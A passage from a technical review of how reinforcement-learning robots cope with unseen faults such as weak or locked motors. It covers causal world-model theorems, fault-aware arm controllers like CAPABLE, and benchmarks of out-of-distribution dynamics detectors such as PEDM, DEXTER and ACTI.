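The measure of difference is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Each environment has its own η, in which ε_opt is how far the policy's value falls short of the best possible, ρ is the minimum probability of reaching the shared state, γ is the discount factor, t is the time of arrival, and ε_gap is the advantage of the good actions over the others. If ρ is 1, γᵗ is 0.9, ε_gap is 1 and ε_opt is 0.09 in both environments, then each η is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. The proof follows the reasoning of the battery example, that identical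 memories produce identical choices, which cannot be right in both environments.

The test used a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent has to reach the end of the upper or lower arm, and in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19 per cent of test episodes. It could have reached 50 per cent by always committing to an arm, but it often failed to commit to either. An agent that received its last three steps succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes, and two agents with recurrent networks succeeded in 75 and 78 per cent. An agent that received the state of the controls as an input succeeded in every episode.

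Yamin and colleagues also tried to decode from the agents' internal activity whether the controls were normal or swapped. When the agents first arrived at the fork, the decoding was no better than guessing. After the agents with memory had entered an arm and returned, it was correct in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. A step in the wrong direction did little harm and could be undone, so the agents could use it to test the controls. A hard push on an overheating motor may cause serious, irreversible damage. Swapped controls also occurred throughout training, and an agent trained only with normal controls would never have needed to remember which kind it had.

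A robot can often respond to any fault by stopping. It has to notice that something has changed, but it doesn't need to know what a broken motor does. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) describes stopping as the prevailing practice, but adds that it is costly when repairs are slow or the robot is hard to reach. Stopping is also no use to an aircraft that loses an engine in flight.

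### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that an agent must have learned a causal model if it responds well to a large set of changes. A causal model consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on other variables. They can fix the variable, shift it or swap its values. A mixture applies several interventions with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which mixture is used and chooses a policy for it. The agent's regret, δ, is measured in expected utility.

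Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- If the agent's policies are optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, they determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility, directly or through others.
- If its regret never exceeds δ, the policies determine an approximate model. When δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.
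- Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find optimal policies under these changes, and an approximate model is enough to find good ones.

An example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent bets on whether a robot will raise a cube, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a half-strength motor, the cube rises with probability r. Now mix two interventions. With probability q the motor is at half strength, and otherwise a crane lifts the cube, so that it always rises. The overall probability that the cube rises is

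qr + (1 − q)

As q increases, this probability falls, and the best bet changes from "rises" to "stays" when it reaches one half, at q = 1 / (2(1 − r)). An observer who sees an optimal agent change its bet at q = 5/7 can therefore infer that r is 0.3. An agent that believes r is 0.1 changes its bet too soon, at q = 0.56. At q = 0.6, it bets that the cube will stay and wins 42 per cent of the time, while the other bet would win 58 per cent. To do well at every q, the agent's policy must reflect nearly the right value of r.

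Training with a healthy motor provides no data on r. The theorems imply that this gap limits what training can guarantee. Richens and Everitt write in their discussion that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and therefore cannot generalise, if its training data do not identify the model.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

The theorems assume that the agent knows what has changed, whereas a robot with a weak motor usually doesn't. This assumption makes the result more general, because an agent that can handle unknown changes could also handle known ones by ignoring the extra information. Any knowledge required to handle known changes is therefore also required to handle unknown ones.

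Richens and Everitt also assume domain dependence, meaning that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment's variables. Without this assumption, an agent could be robust without having learned anything about the environment, which is the same exception that applies to the second premise. The theorems hold for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, failing only in finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

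The "large set" of changes includes all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, so the theorems do not show that a robot needs a complete causal model to cope with one weak motor. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to require some causal knowledge, but less of it.

The most restrictive assumption for robotics is that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This holds for an agent betting on whether a cube will rise, but not for one lifting the cube. The theorems therefore exclude ordinary sequential control, where each action changes the state the agent acts in next. Richens and Everitt used the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, so they expected that later work could remove it.

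### Extensions to agents that act on their environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of this result for decisions that do affect the environment, and show how to apply it to POMDPs. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, gives an algorithm that recovers the causal model from an agent's choices. The algorithm needs optimal policies for a single decision, a known utility function, and a list of the decision's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

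The algorithm in the shorter paper recovers the probabilities of every environment variable except those that the decision directly affects. For a robot, one of those exceptions is the force that a motor produces on command, so the algorithm leaves out the part of the model that a motor fault changes. The longer paper also gives conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model.

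Another extension deals with sequences of actions but keeps the environment fixed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that can achieve many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability P to within

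√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles 51 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, a transition probability of 0.5 is determined to within about 0.11. The theorem assumes the agent observes the full state. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) extends it to partial observations when the environment can return to an earlier situation.

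For a robot with healthy motors, this theorem guarantees a good model of how the robot behaves with those motors, but not with weak ones. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In their example, two variables change together. An agent with accurate transition probabilities can plan for any goal without knowing which variable causes the other, but it needs to know this once an intervention changes one of them.

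A designer can supply the causal model so that the agent does not have to learn it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents each possible change as an intervention on a given model, and the agent maintains a joint belief about the current state and the change that has occurred. For tasks of limited length, the best achievable value remains a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief. Planning methods for ordinary POMDPs depend on that property, so they can still work when the agent does not know which change it faces. However, the designer must already have included the motor fault and its effects in the model.

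### Training near a single context

A designer may know less than a full causal model but still know how the environment responds to a small change in a factor. Chapman and colleagues use this knowledge to train an agent for several contexts with data from only one, c₀. Let f(s, a, c) be the next state after action a in state s and context c. They approximate it by a straight line:

f(s, a, c) ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + (c − c₀) × ∂f/∂c

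The derivative ∂f/∂c is the rate at which the next state changes with the context, evaluated at c₀. The reward is approximated in the same way.

Many learning methods estimate Q(s, a, c), the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and context c. The Bellman equation sets Q equal to the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times Q at the next step. Chapman and colleagues substitute the approximate transitions and rewards into this equation and call the result the context-enhanced Bellman equation. In practice, they take a recorded step from the training context, shift its next state and reward along the straight line, and train the agent on the altered step as if it came from a different context.

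In the earlier example of an arm pushing a block, the acceleration was 6k / (1 + m) for motor strength k and block mass m. With a healthy motor (k = 1) and a 2 kg block, the acceleration and its derivative with respect to k both equal 2. The straight line therefore predicts 1 m/s² at half strength, which is exactly right. Training doesn't have to include a weak motor, because the derivative gives the effect of changing motor strength.

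The prediction is less accurate for mass because acceleration does not fall linearly as the block gets heavier. Starting from 2 kg, the error is 0.05 m/s² at 2.5 kg and 0.17 m/s² at 3 kg. At 6 kg the predicted acceleration is −0.67 m/s², which would mean the block accelerates towards the arm, but the true value is 0.86 m/s². Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the error in Q is at most proportional to the square of the distance from c₀. This holds if the transitions and rewards change smoothly enough and the discount factor is small enough.

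Some faults do not change smoothly. On the Go1, a slightly lower torque limit has no effect during a gentle step, so the derivative is zero, and linear extrapolation predicts that even a dead motor would make no difference. A joint that is either free or locked cannot change by a small amount, so there is no derivative to measure.

The method also assumes that the agent observes the context. An agent trained this way for weak motors would need a reading of the motor's strength, so the method helps the agent respond to a fault but not diagnose it.

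Chapman and colleagues compared their derivative method with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomisation around that context. On a pendulum task, they varied gravity, mass, length and the goal. The derivative method and randomisation both consistently beat ordinary training when gravity or the goal changed, and the derivative method did much better than randomisation for some goals. In two simulated running-robot tasks, the context set only the desired speed or direction, so those results concern new goals rather than new physics. The derivative method did about as well as randomisation for most of these goals, but ordinary training was best at the highest speeds. None of the experiments changed motor strength.

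### Exposure to faults during training

The more direct solution is to vary the factor in training, which removes the first premise. Zhang and colleagues, whose system estimates the health of each joint, also tested whether this exposure is enough by itself. They trained one controller with healthy joints, a second with randomly weakened joints, and a third with the same weakened joints and access to the health estimates. They tested all three in simulation on a two-legged walker, the four-legged Go2, the two-legged Cassie and a Panda arm. Weakened joints kept 70, 50, 30 or 0 per cent of their commanded action.

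The table shows six of the eleven tasks. Scores are average returns for the walking robots and success rates for the arm.

| Task | Healthy training | Exposure to faults only | Exposure and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Walker, running backwards | 184 | 239 | 318 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
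| Arm, stacking a cube | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Exposure alone helped in ten of the eleven tasks, but it never produced more than about two-fifths of the full system's improvement, and on Cassie over flat ground it produced only a twentieth. The full system performed better with a separate estimate for each joint. When it received one number for the severity of the damage instead, it reached 82 per cent of that performance.

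The second controller lacked both the health estimates and the ten-step history from which the system derived them. A policy with a memory but no health labels might have closed part of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. The result still agrees with Yamin and colleagues' experiment at the fork, where training on both sets of controls did little to help an agent that could not tell which set it had.

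However, more information does not always help. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a payload at three fixed positions and tested it inside and outside that range. Policies that could observe the payload's position averaged 31.0, compared with 91.9 for policies that could not. Mráz and Biedenkapp suggest that the policies that observed the position overfitted to the three training positions. When the payload moved during each training episode, policies that observed its position reached 151.4 in tests with a fixed payload.

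The last figure probably overstates the benefit, because it comes from the best of many patterns of movement, chosen by its final test score. In a car-racing task, the best pattern scored 592.3 against 103.6 for fixed payloads when the policies did not observe the position. Policies that did observe it failed under both kinds of training. How a factor varies during training can therefore matter as much as whether it varies, and training a robot in simulation with three levels of motor strength does not necessarily prepare it for a fourth.

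Exposure to faults in training can also make a robot perform worse without them, as when the Go1 walked less accurately on healthy motors. The training prepares the robot for the simulated fault and may not prepare it for others. Zhang and colleagues weakened joints with the same multiplication in training and testing, and they leave locked joints, delayed responses and real hardware to future work.

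### Learning about one joint from another

A robot arm has several joints that work in much the same way. Khoshnazar and colleagues use this similarity to prepare an arm for a fault in a joint that never failed in training. In simplified form, the movement of the hand in one step is

Δx ≈ J₀k₀u₀ + J₁k₁u₁ + … + J₆k₆u₆

Here uᵢ is the movement commanded of joint i, and kᵢ is the fraction of that movement the joint carries out, which is zero for a locked joint. Jᵢ describes how the hand moves when joint i turns. The Jᵢ are the columns of the Jacobian matrix, which a computer can calculate from the arm's geometry and current position.

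If joint 2 is always healthy in training, k₂ is always 1. An ordinary network can then learn what happens when k₀ falls to zero and still respond arbitrarily when k₂ does. CAPABLE limits this by applying one encoder, with the same weights, to each of the seven joints. The encoder receives the last 16 steps of that joint's position, speed and movement, its column of the Jacobian, the arm's commands and the hand's movement, but no joint number. If joint 2 stalls, its history resembles that of any other stalled joint, and the Jacobian shows how the stall affects the hand.

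Another network combines the seven results into a description of what the arm can still do. The system is trained to predict how far each joint and the hand will actually move, which encourages the description to reflect the arm's physical behaviour. The robot's main controller is OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two models that Jo and colleagues tested, and its weights stay fixed. CAPABLE trains a small additional policy by reinforcement learning, with task success as the reward. This policy can alter each of the six arm commands by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. It receives no label identifying the fault or the joint.

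Khoshnazar and colleagues kept 28 of the 40 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. In each, the unaided model succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with a healthy arm, and at least one training fault left some successes and some room for improvement. The training faults were locks on joints 0, 4, 5 and 6. The training data contain no example of a lock on joint 2, whether or not the designer counts that joint's health as a separate factor. Results with joint 2 locked also played no part in choosing the tasks or the settings.

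The main baseline is a single encoder that takes the histories of all seven joints together. It has almost exactly as many parameters as CAPABLE and the same training data, but no built-in similarity between joints. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Healthy arm | Joints that failed in training | Joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT alone | 91.4 | 41.6 | 24.8 |
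| Redistribution of movement to responsive joints, without learning | 81.6 | 61.3 | 32.9 |
| Single encoder for all joints together | 88.1 | 73.8 | 41.9 |
| CAPABLE | 90.8 | 86.7 | 59.3 |
| DEFT, an earlier method with privileged information | 89.7 | 70.1 | 62.8 |

On joint 2, CAPABLE more than doubled the success rate of the unaided model and beat the single encoder by 17.4 percentage points. It was ahead in 24 of the 28 tasks. DEFT did slightly better, but it received the faulty joint's identity and the objects' positions from the simulator. Khoshnazar and colleagues did not compare CAPABLE with Jo and colleagues' J-PARC because J-PARC had no public implementation.

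Success on joint 2 fell to 47.8 per cent without the Jacobian in the current input, to 45.8 per cent when each joint had its own encoder (despite 50 per cent more parameters), and to 43.7 per cent without the task of predicting movements. The advantage therefore came from several parts of the method working together.

A version without history reached 39.4 per cent. It could not use past commands to identify the failed joint, yet it achieved 14.6 points of CAPABLE's 34.5-point improvement over the unaided model. Some useful corrections evidently do not depend on identifying the fault, which limits the second premise. The results for J-PARC also suggested this.

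### Six joints and six kinds of fault

Joint 2 might have been a lucky choice, so Khoshnazar and colleagues repeated the test on eight tasks, excluding a different joint from the training faults each time. The table gives success rates in per cent when the excluded joint locks.

| Excluded joint | Single encoder | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 76.7 |
| 1 | 39.4 | 56.2 |
| 2 | 46.6 | 69.3 |
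| 3 | 39.6 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 44.7 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 67.0 |

CAPABLE was ahead for all six joints. The result for joint 1 is surprising, because Jo and colleagues recorded no successes with that joint locked and attributed this largely to physical limits. The studies used different sets of tasks, and Jo and colleagues' zero was for another model, π0.5, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a success rate of zero for one controller is weak evidence that a task is impossible.

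The results differ when the kind of fault is also new. Khoshnazar and colleagues tested the systems trained only on permanent locks with five other kinds of fault in joint 2. Success rates are again in per cent, and all except the rate for the permanent lock are averages over three settings.

| Fault in joint 2 | OpenVLA-OFT alone | Single encoder | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lock | 24.8 | 41.9 | 59.3 |
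| Extra damping | 45.8 | 55.6 | 67.8 |
| Extra friction | 40.6 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Lock that begins during the episode | 50.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 |
| Partial strength | 44.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Restricted range | 32.7 | 54.7 | 48.2 |

CAPABLE kept its advantage for damping, friction and late locks, which suppress movement much as a permanent lock does. It lost the advantage when the joint kept only 75, 50 or 25 per cent of its strength, and when the joint moved normally but over a restricted range. Both systems still did much better than the unaided model on these faults, but the shared encoder's benefit was limited to faults that resembled those in training.

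Khoshnazar and colleagues also tried three tasks on a real Panda arm, with ten attempts per task for each system. CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of the 30 attempts and the single encoder in 13. With joint 2 locked, CAPABLE succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the single encoder in four, but this is too few attempts to establish a difference for that joint alone. The systems had trained only in a simulated copy of the workspace, so the result is evidence of transfer to a real arm. It is not yet evidence of transfer to a real mechanical failure, because software held the joint still and the motors were healthy.

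### What each route assumes about the unseen factor

Each of these methods uses a designer's assumption in place of the missing data. The assumptions differ between methods, as do the changes that would make them false.

| Source of preparation | Assumption about the unseen factor | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One safe response | The same action is acceptable whatever the factor does | An engine failure in flight, if the only prepared response is to stop |
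| A supplied causal model | The model already contains the fault and its effects | A fault that the designer did not include |
| Known derivatives | The effect is smooth, its rate of change is known, and the agent can observe the factor | A lower torque limit that has no effect until a movement reaches it |
| Varying the factor | The simulated values resemble the ones the robot will meet | A worn motor that responds late, if training only weakened its commands |
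| A shared encoder | The fault looks like one that another joint had in training, and the arm's geometry is known | A motor at partial strength, after training on locks |

A bent link would be difficult for all but the first. A designer who had not thought of it would supply no simulator setting, model or derivative for it. CAPABLE might not detect it as a loss of strength in any joint, because each joint would still turn as commanded. The Jacobian would describe an arm with a straight link, so the corrections could move the hand the wrong way.

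## Detecting a change by watching

A belief encoder can only match data to the conditions it learned in training, so engineers need a separate program, called a detector, to warn them when none of those conditions fits. Passive detection looks for a change in the data that the agent's ordinary behaviour produces. It takes none of the agent's time and adds no risky movements, but it can't detect a change while that behaviour produces no evidence of it.

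### From a prediction to an alarm

To build a typical passive detector, engineers run the trained policy in its normal environment, without faults, and fit a model to the recorded transitions that predicts the next state from the current state and action. During operation, the detector gives each new transition a surprise score, which increases with the distance between the predicted and actual next states. A single high score is weak evidence of a change, so the detector averages or sums recent scores and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. Engineers choose this threshold beforehand on additional fault-free runs, so they need no examples of faults to build the detector.

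The arm from the earlier example might have only ever pushed a 2 kg block with a healthy motor. Its model then predicts an acceleration of 2 m/s² for a 6 N push. If the motor drops to half strength, the readings average 1 m/s². The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so a typical reading is now two standard deviations from the prediction. Noise alone produces an error at least that large about once in 20 steps, so one such reading is weak evidence of a change, but a run of them is strong evidence.

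Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early set of tests for this approach, with seven simulated environments and eight kinds of change. Four kinds affected the sensors. The others were wind from either side, altered gravity and changes to the agent's body, including its motor power. Danesh and Fern's detectors predicted future observations from past ones, without using the agent's actions.

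Danesh and Fern measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over four prediction models, AUROC ranged across environments from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The detectors also raised alarms on roughly 10 per cent of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern considered far too many for practical use.

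### PEDM

Haider and colleagues proposed the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, in their 2023 paper, and later studies use it as the standard of comparison. It consists of several neural networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the clean transitions. Given the current state and action, each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and draws several samples from it. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write the score for the step from time t to t + 1 as

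z_t = min over m and k of ‖ s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^(m,k) ‖²

Here s_{t+1} is the real next state and ŝ_{t+1}^(m,k) is sample k from network m. The score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest sample, so it is high only if no network drew a sample close to that state. The detector is therefore less likely to flag events that are hard to predict even in normal operation, such as the exact moment a foot touches the ground, because the samples for such an event are widely spread and one of them is likely to land near the real next state.

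PEDM assumes that the clean runs covered the states and actions the agent will meet, and that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state. A hidden factor that varies, such as a cube's mass, breaks the second assumption.

Because PEDM receives the action, it can detect some faults that feedback control masks. In the earlier example, the controller compensated for a half-strength motor by doubling its command to 4 N. A model trained on the 1 kg block with a full-strength motor, including commands of 4 N, would predict 4 m/s², twice the real acceleration.

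### The cumulative sum

A small fault may never produce one very surprising step. The cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, adds up modest surprises until they amount to something:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

The surprise at time t is e_t, and ν (nu) is its average on clean runs. The formula subtracts a small slack k at every step so that the sum g_t tends to fall when nothing is wrong. The maximum keeps g_t from going below zero, because otherwise a long normal period would make it very negative and delay the detection of a later fault. The detector raises an alarm when g_t passes a threshold.

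For the arm, let e_t be the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the sensor noise. Its clean average is 1, and with the half-strength motor the average rises to 1 + (1/0.5)² = 5. With a slack of 1, the sum falls by 1 per step on average while the motor is at full strength and grows by 3 per step on average after it weakens, so it would pass a threshold of 15 about five steps after the change.

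A motor at 90 per cent strength is much harder to detect. The acceleration is 1.8 m/s² and the average surprise is 1.16, so with a slack of 1 the sum still tends to fall. With a slack of 0.1, it would grow by 0.06 per step. But on clean runs the sum would then fall by only 0.1 per step, and noise would often push it past the threshold unless the engineers also raised the threshold, which would delay the alarm. When they choose the slack, the engineers are therefore deciding how small a fault is worth detecting.

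### Detectors that do not predict the next state

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that prediction errors don't reveal disturbances that hardly affect any single step but follow a pattern over time. Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strength of different frequencies. It passes each variable's statistics to a separate isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data. Unusual points end up alone after fewer splits and so get higher anomaly scores. DEXTER then averages the forests' scores.

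DEXTER's strengths and weaknesses are nearly the reverse of PEDM's. When Nasvytis and colleagues fed the detectors pure noise and made it correlated over time without changing its strength, PEDM scored 0.50 to 0.51 and DEXTER 0.83 to 0.89. For severe changes in the strength of the agent's actions, PEDM scored 0.94 on a cart that balances a pole and 0.95 on a simulated reaching arm, while DEXTER scored 0.64 and 0.69. DEXTER does not use the actions, so it can detect a weak motor only if the motion itself has an unusual shape.

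A variant called DEXTER+C feeds the scores into a cumulative sum. To set the threshold, it records the highest sum reached in each clean episode and picks a value that only a chosen share of those episodes, such as 1 per cent, exceed. This sets the false-alarm rate per episode instead of per step.

*DEEDEE* keeps DEXTER's isolation forests but replaces its statistics, 794 for each state variable, with two. One is the average of the last ten values. The other compares the latest value x_w with the earlier values x_i in the window:

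similarity = s × exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σ (x_w − x_i)²

The constants s and σ control its sensitivity. The average responds when a variable settles at a new level, and the similarity responds when the variable's short-term movement changes. DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with time-correlated noise, and it trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four for PEDM. However, it needs a further 100 episodes to tune σ. On the reaching arm with severely altered actions, it scored 0.65, far below PEDM's 0.95. Two statistics may be enough to detect many sensor faults, but like DEXTER's, they leave out the command, which matters most when a motor fails.

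### A guarantee based on clean data

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aim for a guaranteed detection rate. They train five networks to compress and reconstruct each next state, given the previous one. Reconstruction works best for transitions that were common in the clean runs. The detector flags a step when all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold.

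The detector's threshold is chosen by conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new score among scores from a calibration set. The errors from clean runs are sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the value a fraction δ of the way up. The detector is claimed to catch at least a fraction 1 − δ of out-of-distribution steps.

Clean data alone cannot support this claim, because they don't show how large the errors will be under a fault. The standard guarantee of conformal prediction covers new data of the same kind as the calibration data, which here means clean steps. Extending it to faults requires assuming that a fault makes the errors at least as large as normal. Even then, the 1 − δ figure holds for a single network, but the rule requires all five to agree.

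The threshold also has to be so low that, with δ = 0.05, it lies below 95 per cent of the clean errors. The chance that at least one of the five errors at a clean step falls below it is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the detector flags at least three quarters of clean steps. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate leads to a high false-positive rate, which they use several networks to reduce.

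Their experiments report AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold and so does not test the guarantee. The detector did well by that measure. When they changed the motor strength of a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 0.860, close to PEDM's 0.853. In a lunar-lander simulation with altered gravity, wind or turbulence, it scored 0.714 and PEDM scored 0.632.

### Scores that drift on their own

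Many tests of these detectors introduce a fault partway through an episode, count every earlier step as normal and every later step as faulty, and calculate AUROC from the two groups. Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and *DEEDEE* all did this. But scores can change during an episode even if nothing goes wrong. For example, a lander descends, touches the ground and comes to rest, and some of these phases are harder to predict than others.

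A useless detector that only counts the steps since the start would get a perfect AUROC of 1 in such a test, because every faulty step comes later than every normal one. It would get the same AUROC even if the fault had no effect.

In the cart-pole experiments of Nasvytis and colleagues, DEXTER scored 0.76 for a minor change to the agent's actions and 0.64 for a severe one. It scored higher on minor changes than on severe ones for all five kinds of change they took from Haider and colleagues. This is odd, because the minor changes barely affected the agent's reward. Drift is one possible explanation, but nobody has checked.

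A matched-time comparison controls for ordinary drift. Researchers rerun each faulty episode from the same random seed without the fault, then compare the faulty steps with the clean run's steps at the same times. Both groups contain the same time steps, so drift raises both equally.

### Nine changes to a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues built *OOD-RL-Bench* around this comparison. They demonstrated it on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a small craft by firing one of three engines or none. A single trained policy controlled the lander throughout. They trained eight detectors on 30 clean runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine changes. Each test run lasted up to 500 steps, with the change starting a third of the way through.

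For five of the changes, Mittag and colleagues altered a stored recording of a clean run, for example by adding noise to the sensor readings. The other four changes affected the lander's actions or motion, so the researchers applied them while the simulation was running and let the policy react. The table gives the best detector for each change. The last column gives the share of clean steps that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps.

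| Change | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Readings that drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Readings that shift to a new level | State density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% |
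| Stuck engine command | State density | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| Exaggerated movement at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Exaggerated movement that builds up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% |
| Exaggerated movement only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% |

Corrupted readings are easy to detect unless they are only delayed, because a delayed reading is a normal value at the wrong time. Changes to the actuators and the dynamics are harder to detect. For example, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the steps with a stuck engine also flags half of all clean steps.

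The best detector for the stuck engine estimates how common each state was in the clean runs and ignores the actions. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this as a diagnosis of the actuator, because the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states and the detector responded to those. Matching runs by time does not remove this effect, since the faulty run and its matched clean run diverge once the fault begins. A high score may therefore come partly from steps at which the fault has already put the lander in unusual states.

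Drift was clearest in a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar stretches of movement grow apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when late steps were compared with early ones, but only 0.539, barely better than chance, in the matched-time comparison. When Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had begun partway through fault-free runs, the detector still scored an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM lost much less between the first two comparisons, falling from 0.935 to 0.874, and was the best detector overall.

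A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm either. PEDM's threshold was the highest score on a separate set of clean transitions, so a single odd but harmless transition could set it very high. On average, PEDM raised an alarm 272 steps after the change, out of a possible 334, and it never raised one when only the main engine's effect had changed. The detector based on window statistics had a lower AUROC, 0.839, but took 49 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues had seen something similar on the reaching arm. PEDM combined with a cumulative sum had a nearly perfect AUROC for a severe change to the actions, but it took 197 steps, almost the whole episode, to flag the change.

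Detection depends on the size of a change as well as its kind. When each movement of the lander was 15 per cent larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was only 0.608. It rose to 0.927 when the movements were more than twice their normal size. All these figures come from one policy in one environment.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Within months, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) published a larger comparison, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested fifteen detectors on the lunar lander, a swinging two-link pendulum, three simulated walking or running bodies and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. For each environment, they trained ten policies and repeated the whole procedure with each one. They set the severity of every fault before running any detector, so that they could not choose levels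 that favoured their own detector.

Their detector, ACTI, rests on an idea from physics about processes that look different when run backwards. One network predicts the next state from the current state and action. Another works in reverse, predicting the current state from the next state and the same action. The basic quantity is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

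A transition that is hard to predict forwards may be equally hard to predict backwards, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the ordinary difficulty and leave what is abnormal. ACTI then compares i_t with its usual value at that point in an episode:

z_t = | i_t − μ(t) | / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i at time t on clean runs. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z. The table shows matched-time results for ACTI and some competing methods. Delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the alarm, using thresholds that give false alarms on about 5 per cent of clean steps.

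| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen methods and was more than a hundred times faster than PEDM at scoring a transition. Its lead was largest for the mildest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827.

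Yet the idea that gave ACTI its name did not measurably improve detection. Mittag and colleagues tested a version with only the forward network, and its AUROC did not differ significantly from ACTI's. It raised alarms about two steps sooner and did slightly better on a related measure of precision, so they recommend this simpler version. They suggest that the comparison with μ(t) may already remove part of the difficulty that the reverse network was meant to cancel.

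Two simpler changes did help in tests with faults of medium severity. Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC by 0.040, and comparing each score with the usual value for its time step, instead of one overall average, added 0.009. The second change depends on episodes following a similar timetable, so it suits a robot that repeats one task from a fixed start better than one that works continuously.

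Including the agent's action raised AUROC by only 0.010, although the alarm also came about six steps earlier. In a pilot with one policy and no matched-time comparison, the AUROC gain had appeared to be 0.09. Mittag and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the policies, which nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state.

Besides the pilot, a test on completely clean runs showed signs of drift. When the later part of these runs was labelled as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, separated it from the earlier part.

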